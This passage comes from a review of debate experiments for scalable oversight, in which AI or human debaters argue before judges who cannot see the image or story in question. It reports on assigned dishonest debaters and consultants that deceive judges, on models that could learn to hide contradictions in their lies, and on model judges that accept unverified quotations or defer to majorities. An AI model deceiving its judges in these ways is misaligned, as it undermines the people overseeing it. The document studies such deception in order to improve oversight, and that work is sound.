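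To solve this, the researchers let the opponent name a class only after all the cells are visible, while the first debater must still commit at the start. The opponent cannot make the game pointless by agreeing in advance, but must eventually defend an answer instead of only criticising. However, the opponent no longer has to precommit, and the 2018 results suggest that a debater who can wait to choose a lie is harder to beat. With the trained judges that saw the debaters' classes, the new rule performed about as well as the others.

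Another attempt failed because the researchers trained the judge to decide only whether the first debater's class was right, not which of the ten classes was correct. In 10 of 13 tests, the first debater ended up naming the true class about 10% of the time, no better than chance, even as the judge's training score kept improving. A likely explanation is that if most claims are false, a judge can score well by rejecting them, and the debaters then gain nothing by telling the truth.

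#### Signals without words

The debaters could reveal cells but could not say anything about the rest of the image. As a minimal substitute for arguments, the researchers let them attach a 0 or a 1 to each cell they revealed. These signals had no fixed meaning, so the debaters and judge had to develop one during training. The judge learned to respond to them, but its accuracy hardly changed. The debaters seem to have used most of the signals to repeat the class the first debater had already named.

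The researchers suspect that arguments help mainly when the judge is short of computing power. They think a judge with unlimited computing power could work out every relevant argument from the fragments alone. This is true of arguments about fragments the judge can see, but not of claims about hidden material, such as the parity of unrevealed bits. Four signals with no agreed meaning are a poor test of such claims.

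### Debaters who can see and a judge who cannot

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) studied the opposite arrangement, in which debaters argue in words and the judge sees none of the image. The debaters were four open models with about seven billion parameters each that can process both images and text. The judge was a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, so it was weaker than the debaters only in that it could not see.

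The questions came from three existing tests: MME (yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows), MathVista (mathematical questions about figures), and MMMU (questions that require college-level knowledge). Two models debated a question only if they had given different answers, and each defended its own answer for two rounds. In consultancy, one model defended its answer for two rounds while the judge asked it questions.

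The judge also received each debater's description of the image. It was instructed to list every point the debaters made and rate each one for relevance, plausibility and credibility. It then had to set aside any point without top marks and check each remaining point against the description from the debater who made it.

| Model | Its accuracy alone | Judge's accuracy after consultancy | Judge's accuracy after debate |
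|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

All these figures cover only the questions on which the model disagreed with another model. They look low partly because at least one model in each pair must be wrong. About 47% of the debates were on yes-or-no questions, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

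Debate did better than consultancy for every model, by 12.8 points for the weakest but only 0.6 for the strongest. Part of the difference may come from debate giving the judge two answers and two descriptions instead of one of each. Adhikari and Lapata did not report how well the judge would have done with both descriptions and no arguments, which would have helped to separate the effect of the extra information from that of the arguments. When one model was much more accurate than its opponent, the judge tended to do worse than that model alone.

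In debate, each model persuaded the judge about as often as it was right. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge much more often than it was right. A judge that hears only one side may too readily accept a detailed account of an image it cannot see.

The example of the hidden coin assumes a liar who describes exactly what an honest debater would have seen, so it does not contradict these results. The models in these experiments argued for answers they had judged correct, and a model that has misread a chart may still describe parts of it correctly and so contradict itself. A model trained to win could learn to remove such contradictions. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model that hallucinates details of the image can mislead the judge. For future work, they suggest giving the judge partial access to the image, which would again reveal a fragment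 to the judge.

They then trained two models that process images on the judge's written explanations and tested them on question sets left out of the training. Explanations from debate raised the average score of LLaVA-1.5, which had taken no part in the debates, from 45.3% to 52.1%, while explanations from consultancy lowered it to 43.4%. LLaVA-OneVision improved from 63.2% to 67.5% with debate and to 65.0% with consultancy. The trained models may partly have learned to reason from the judge, which was more than four times their size. But the same judge wrote both sets of explanations, so its size alone cannot explain why debate led to higher scores than consultancy.

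### From 784 pixels to 10 billion

All the images in these experiments were far smaller than the 10-gigapixel sky image, which has about 13 million times as many pixels as an MNIST digit. The judges also saw a relatively large share of each image. Four cells out of 36 are 11% of the picture. The same share of the sky image would fill more than 500 full-HD screens, and looking at each for ten seconds would take about an hour and a half.

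Exact play also becomes impractical. Cutting the sky into 4,800 screen-sized tiles would give about 22 trillion ways to choose four of them. A program that tested a million selections a second would need more than eight months to try them all for one image. Real debaters would have to choose tiles by understanding the image.

The judges may be the hardest part to scale up. The experimenters could train them because MNIST comes with 60,000 labelled training images, which teach a judge how a few pixels relate to the right answer. No similar set of labelled examples exists for training a judge to decide from observations of the sky whether cosmic inflation took place.

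## Experiments with hidden texts

Irving and colleagues suggested hiding a Wikipedia page from the judge, but later researchers have mostly hidden short stories from QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, many of them old science fiction. The experiments favour hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everybody got right with unlimited time.

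In a typical hidden-passage experiment, both debaters can read a story and are given a question about it. One defends the right answer and the other defends the wrong answer that readers found most tempting. The judge sees only the question, the two answers, the arguments and any passages the debaters quote. Software marks a quotation as genuine only if it matches the story word for word. General knowledge is little help because the stories are fiction. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges before each debate how likely each answer was to be right, and 91% of the time the judges gave probabilities between 45% and 55%.

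The earliest studies let judges look at the story for a limited time, which was 90 seconds in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) and five minutes in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Michael and colleagues withheld the story completely, and three teams adapted their design for AI debaters: *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). The models in all these studies were far weaker than current ones.

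| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge's access to the story | What each debater could write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Hired writers | 194 online workers | 90 seconds | 500 characters, plus one to three quotations of up to 250 characters |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | 16 hired judges | 5 minutes per decision | The same, then a counter-argument with quotations |
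| Michael and colleagues | People, and GPT-4 | People | None | 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotations |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People and AI models | None | Three arguments of up to 150 words |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four AI models | None | Three arguments with checked quotations |
| Arnesen and colleagues | A small Llama 3 model | A trained GPT-4-Turbo | None | Two speeches with checked quotations |

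The stories in Michael and colleagues' sample averaged 27,700 characters, and those in Khan and colleagues' sample had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Some of the stories that Arnesen and colleagues used were longer than 10,000 tokens.

### Quotations helped more than arguments

In the one-turn study, each writer argued for an assigned answer and highlighted supporting passages. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the highlighted passages, and some saw the arguments as well. Judges had 90 seconds, enough to read perhaps 400 words, but they could also search the story for particular words.

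Parrish and colleagues picked wrong answers that had fooled hurried readers, wrong answers that careful readers considered the most tempting, or ones that met both tests. Judges' accuracy was as follows:

| Wrong answer had tempted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of reader | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
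| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, although Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments. Judges were also about four points more likely to choose an answer for each extra quotation in its favour, so a debater had a reason to quote more even if the passages proved little.

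One possible explanation was that the writers never answered each other, so for the two-turn study Parrish and colleagues hired new writers to rebut each existing argument. Judges who had only the story and the quotations answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Those who also read the arguments answered 72.8% correctly, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure did not make the arguments useful either.

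One question from that study asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge with the story could have confirmed this by searching for "bounty", but no quotation can prove it. The writer who attacked the wrong answer used the next best evidence, a line in which the ship says its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

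Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they hid the story completely from the judge. They compared debates that used only quotations, only arguments, or both. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone, which made it easier for a debater to lie. They kept arguments in their main experiments because people find debates with arguments more natural to read.

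This finding need not contradict the theoretical results, in which the judge relies mainly on debaters' claims about unseen material. A few well-chosen passages can usually settle a question about a short story, so the debaters had little use for the kind of claim that helps most in theory, such as a total that an opponent can dispute by narrowing the disagreement to one fragment.

The pattern also explains much of the apparent conflict between the early and later results. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had the quotations and some access to the story. The later studies tested whether quotations and arguments together were better than one adviser or no help. Khan and colleagues' debates also failed the earlier test, since their model judge did better without the arguments.

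Other differences between the studies seem less important. Michael and colleagues' debates were longer and more flexible, and their judges could ask questions. But Khan and colleagues found that people judged equally well whether or not they could ask questions, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one-round and three-round debates.

### What a single adviser can hide

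The later studies mainly compare debate with consultancy. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer to argue for half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right 50% of the time.

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them students from New York University's debating team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a narrowly statistically significant difference. Michael and colleagues estimated that people who had read the whole story would choose correctly about 92.5% of the time. The comparison between debate and consultancy is not perfectly controlled, because they introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began, and the participants changed in that time.

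Judges also had to say how confident they were. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they asked for. A judge who answered 50% immediately would score −1, while one who gave the right answer only a 10% chance would score −3.3. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges of consultancies would have scored better on average by immediately answering 50% every time.

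Consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates (about 970 characters, or one long paragraph), but the extra evidence did not make up for the missing opponent. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to quote more because their claims were untrustworthy, whereas a debater's claim gained credibility if the opponent did not challenge it. People would then be applying the concession rule from the cat-or-dog game. It is also possible that dishonest consultants chose less useful passages.

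Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. Michael and colleagues recorded no such failures in debates, where the opponent could quote the missing passage. A judge who doesn't know that a passage exists can't easily ask for it, and the researchers expected this problem to get worse with larger bodies of evidence and with advisers who are better at hiding things.

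In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in a third, the judge stopped too early. These percentages are rough because each condition produced only about 25 wrong verdicts.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges 78% accurate in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 used only about a quarter of the space allowed for new quotations in debates, and 35% of what it quoted there repeated earlier passages. When it acted as a consultant, judges were more accurate if it defended the wrong answer (87%) than if it defended the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to spot. If so, an opponent would have had little to add.

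### Debaters trained to win

Khan and colleagues made their AI debaters more persuasive by having a model write 16 versions of each argument and letting another model pick the most convincing. This time debate had a clear advantage:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo reached 92.5% accuracy when it could read the story itself. To test how debaters' skill affects the judge, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models. The judge chose the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants were. Stronger debaters also tended to use longer quotations and were less likely to invent them.

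The model judge did poorly in consultancy partly because it agreed with consultants too readily. Arnesen and colleagues point out that it sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which keeps its accuracy close to 50% however good the evidence is. They avoided this by training their own judge on people's verdicts from earlier experiments, much as Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018.

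They then trained a small model to debate against copies of itself, rewarding each speech according to the judge's likely final confidence in its side. The training did not use the correct answers. On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before this training. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Models trained as consultants seemed to quote less as training went on, and nearly all the quotations in their second speech repeated those in the first. Training the consultants did not make the judge more accurate.

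Arnesen and colleagues also tested which part of a debate helps the judge. They tried two forms of consultancy in which separate consultants argue for the two answers but never see each other's speeches.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

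Seven points of debate's nine-point advantage over a single consultant therefore came without either side answering the other. The other two may be partly due to the debaters' training against an opponent, since the consultants had learned to persuade on their own. The judge was just as accurate when each side gave only one speech, which left no room for replies, as when each gave two. In these experiments, the judge seems to have benefited mostly from seeing the best evidence for each answer.

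### Finding evidence or checking it

A possible objection is that debaters in these experiments help mainly by showing the judge passages from a text it cannot open. If so, debate may help a judge find evidence but do little to help it check an argument, and debate's advantage should shrink once the judge can read the text.

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. These were a set of yes-or-no questions about short articles, a set of very hard science questions with an article explaining the answer, and QuALITY. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and images, the judge could see everything the debaters could.

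When the article was hidden from the judge, debate was better than consultancy or no help for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. All four judges did best when they read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy but was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. On the text tasks, GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

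Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser defended the answer it believed. On the tasks with hidden articles, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall when it faced no opponent. When it had chosen wrongly, however, judges noticed the error far more often in a debate. Someone who wants an answer from a reliable adviser may therefore get slightly less accurate results by adding an opponent. A developer who uses the judge's verdicts for training has more to gain from debate, since rewarding false answers teaches the model to give more of them.

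Debate has done better at verifying answers in experiments with more recent models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes the same distinction between retrieving evidence and verifying an answer, and tests only verification. One model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge, who can see the whole problem and solution, then decides whether the solution is right. The consultancy version has no critic. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong solutions.

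| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

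A simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic was present, and treated its objections as statements to summarise. This rule is plausible but needs more testing, since it is based on only five pairs. Further replies added no measurable benefit, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments.

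So the objection is too strong if it means that debate never improves checking. But even these critics helped partly by finding things the judge had missed. Their most useful contributions included an input on which a program failed and a grid that contradicted the proposed solution. The judge had everything it needed to find these errors but had not looked in the right place.

The objection still weakens the case for using debate to supervise systems that reason better than their judges. But it is close to a recommendation when the material is too large for the judge to read, because the judge then needs a method that finds the important pages. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, sessions of about 1,000 words raised judges' accuracy from near 50% to 84%, while reading the story would have raised it to about 92.5%. The judges gained four fifths of the possible benefit from about a fifth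 of the words.

The fairest comparison for debate is with other ways of finding evidence, such as a search tool or two advisers who work separately. In Arnesen and colleagues' test, two separate advisers scored within two points of debate. Parrish and colleagues' one-turn study is the only one of these experiments that shows what opposing quotations add when judges can search for themselves. Its set-up is also closer to a real archive than a story the judge cannot open, because a lawyer can usually open any document in an archive but has no time to read them all.

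### People and models as judges

Models may have to judge most debates about large queries, but in Khan and colleagues' experiments, people were 12 percentage points more accurate than the model judges. The models tended to favor longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. They also sometimes accepted quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. This defeats the purpose of a revelation, but software could prevent it by deleting any quotation that fails the check.

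Human judges were also better at knowing when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. The model judges were overconfident, so their stated confidence was less useful for deciding which debates to recheck.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human judges with much newer models, using debates without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as whether a market for supersonic air travel ever existed. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words. The judges, who included ordinary people and eight AI models, chose an answer before and after reading the debate. Carro and colleagues arranged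 the groups so that about half of the judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not change significantly with a single consultant (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the models were not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

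The title claims more than these figures can support. The two models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than people who started below 50%. Hiding a text would make the comparison fairer, because neither people nor models could know the answer beforehand. Carro and colleagues also say that people applied what they had learned to related questions, but the rise they report on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

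Several judges together did better than one in some conditions. When people's votes were weighted, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. Larger panels of models did not do significantly better. When similar models discussed a case first, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one, even if it had started out more confident. This is a reason to be careful about replacing one human judge with a committee of similar models.

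### Small texts in place of large ones

The judges in these experiments could have read the stories if the experimenters had not withheld them. A person can read a 5,000-word story in about 20 minutes. A current model with a million-token context window could take in more than 140 such stories at once, and having Claude Opus 5.5 read one would cost less than three cents. None of the hidden-text studies described here used a code repository, document archive or collection of books that was too large for its judge to read.

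Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would apply to a scientific debate that draws on the published literature. Michael and colleagues are more hopeful, because their judges reached good verdicts after seeing very little of the story.

In the experiments, the judge saw an average of 970 characters per debate, or 3.5% of the text. In a million-token archive of 2,500 pages, 970 characters would be about 0.02% of the text, and 3.5% would be nearly 90 pages. A single paragraph might still be enough if it contains the answer, but it is much less likely to be enough if the answer depends on how often something happens.

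Finding the paragraph would also be harder. In the experiments, the debaters could read and reread the entire story as often as they liked, yet Michael and colleagues' honest debaters failed to make good use of important evidence in about 7% of all debates. Khan and colleagues found that their human judges' mistakes most often resulted from a weak case by the honest debater, usually because of badly chosen quotations. Debaters who must find one memo among a million documents will probably miss more evidence.

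The questions were also limited to ones that a few passages could usually settle, such as what a character wanted or what an event meant. No study included a question about a total or an average over a large collection, so none tested whether debaters can narrow a dispute about the whole text down to one fragment. This may be one reason why extra rounds made so little difference. In a debate over a count of galaxies, the seventh round is necessary because the judge cannot see the false count before then.

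In a closer test, experimenters could join 1,000 stories into one text of about seven million tokens and ask in how many of them the narrator dies. Debaters with a million-token context window could hold only about a seventh of the text at once, so they would have to search it, commit to totals and challenge each other's counts. People would need to read every story once to establish the right answer. At 20 minutes a story, that would take about 330 hours, roughly a third of the time that human judges spent on Khan and colleagues' study.
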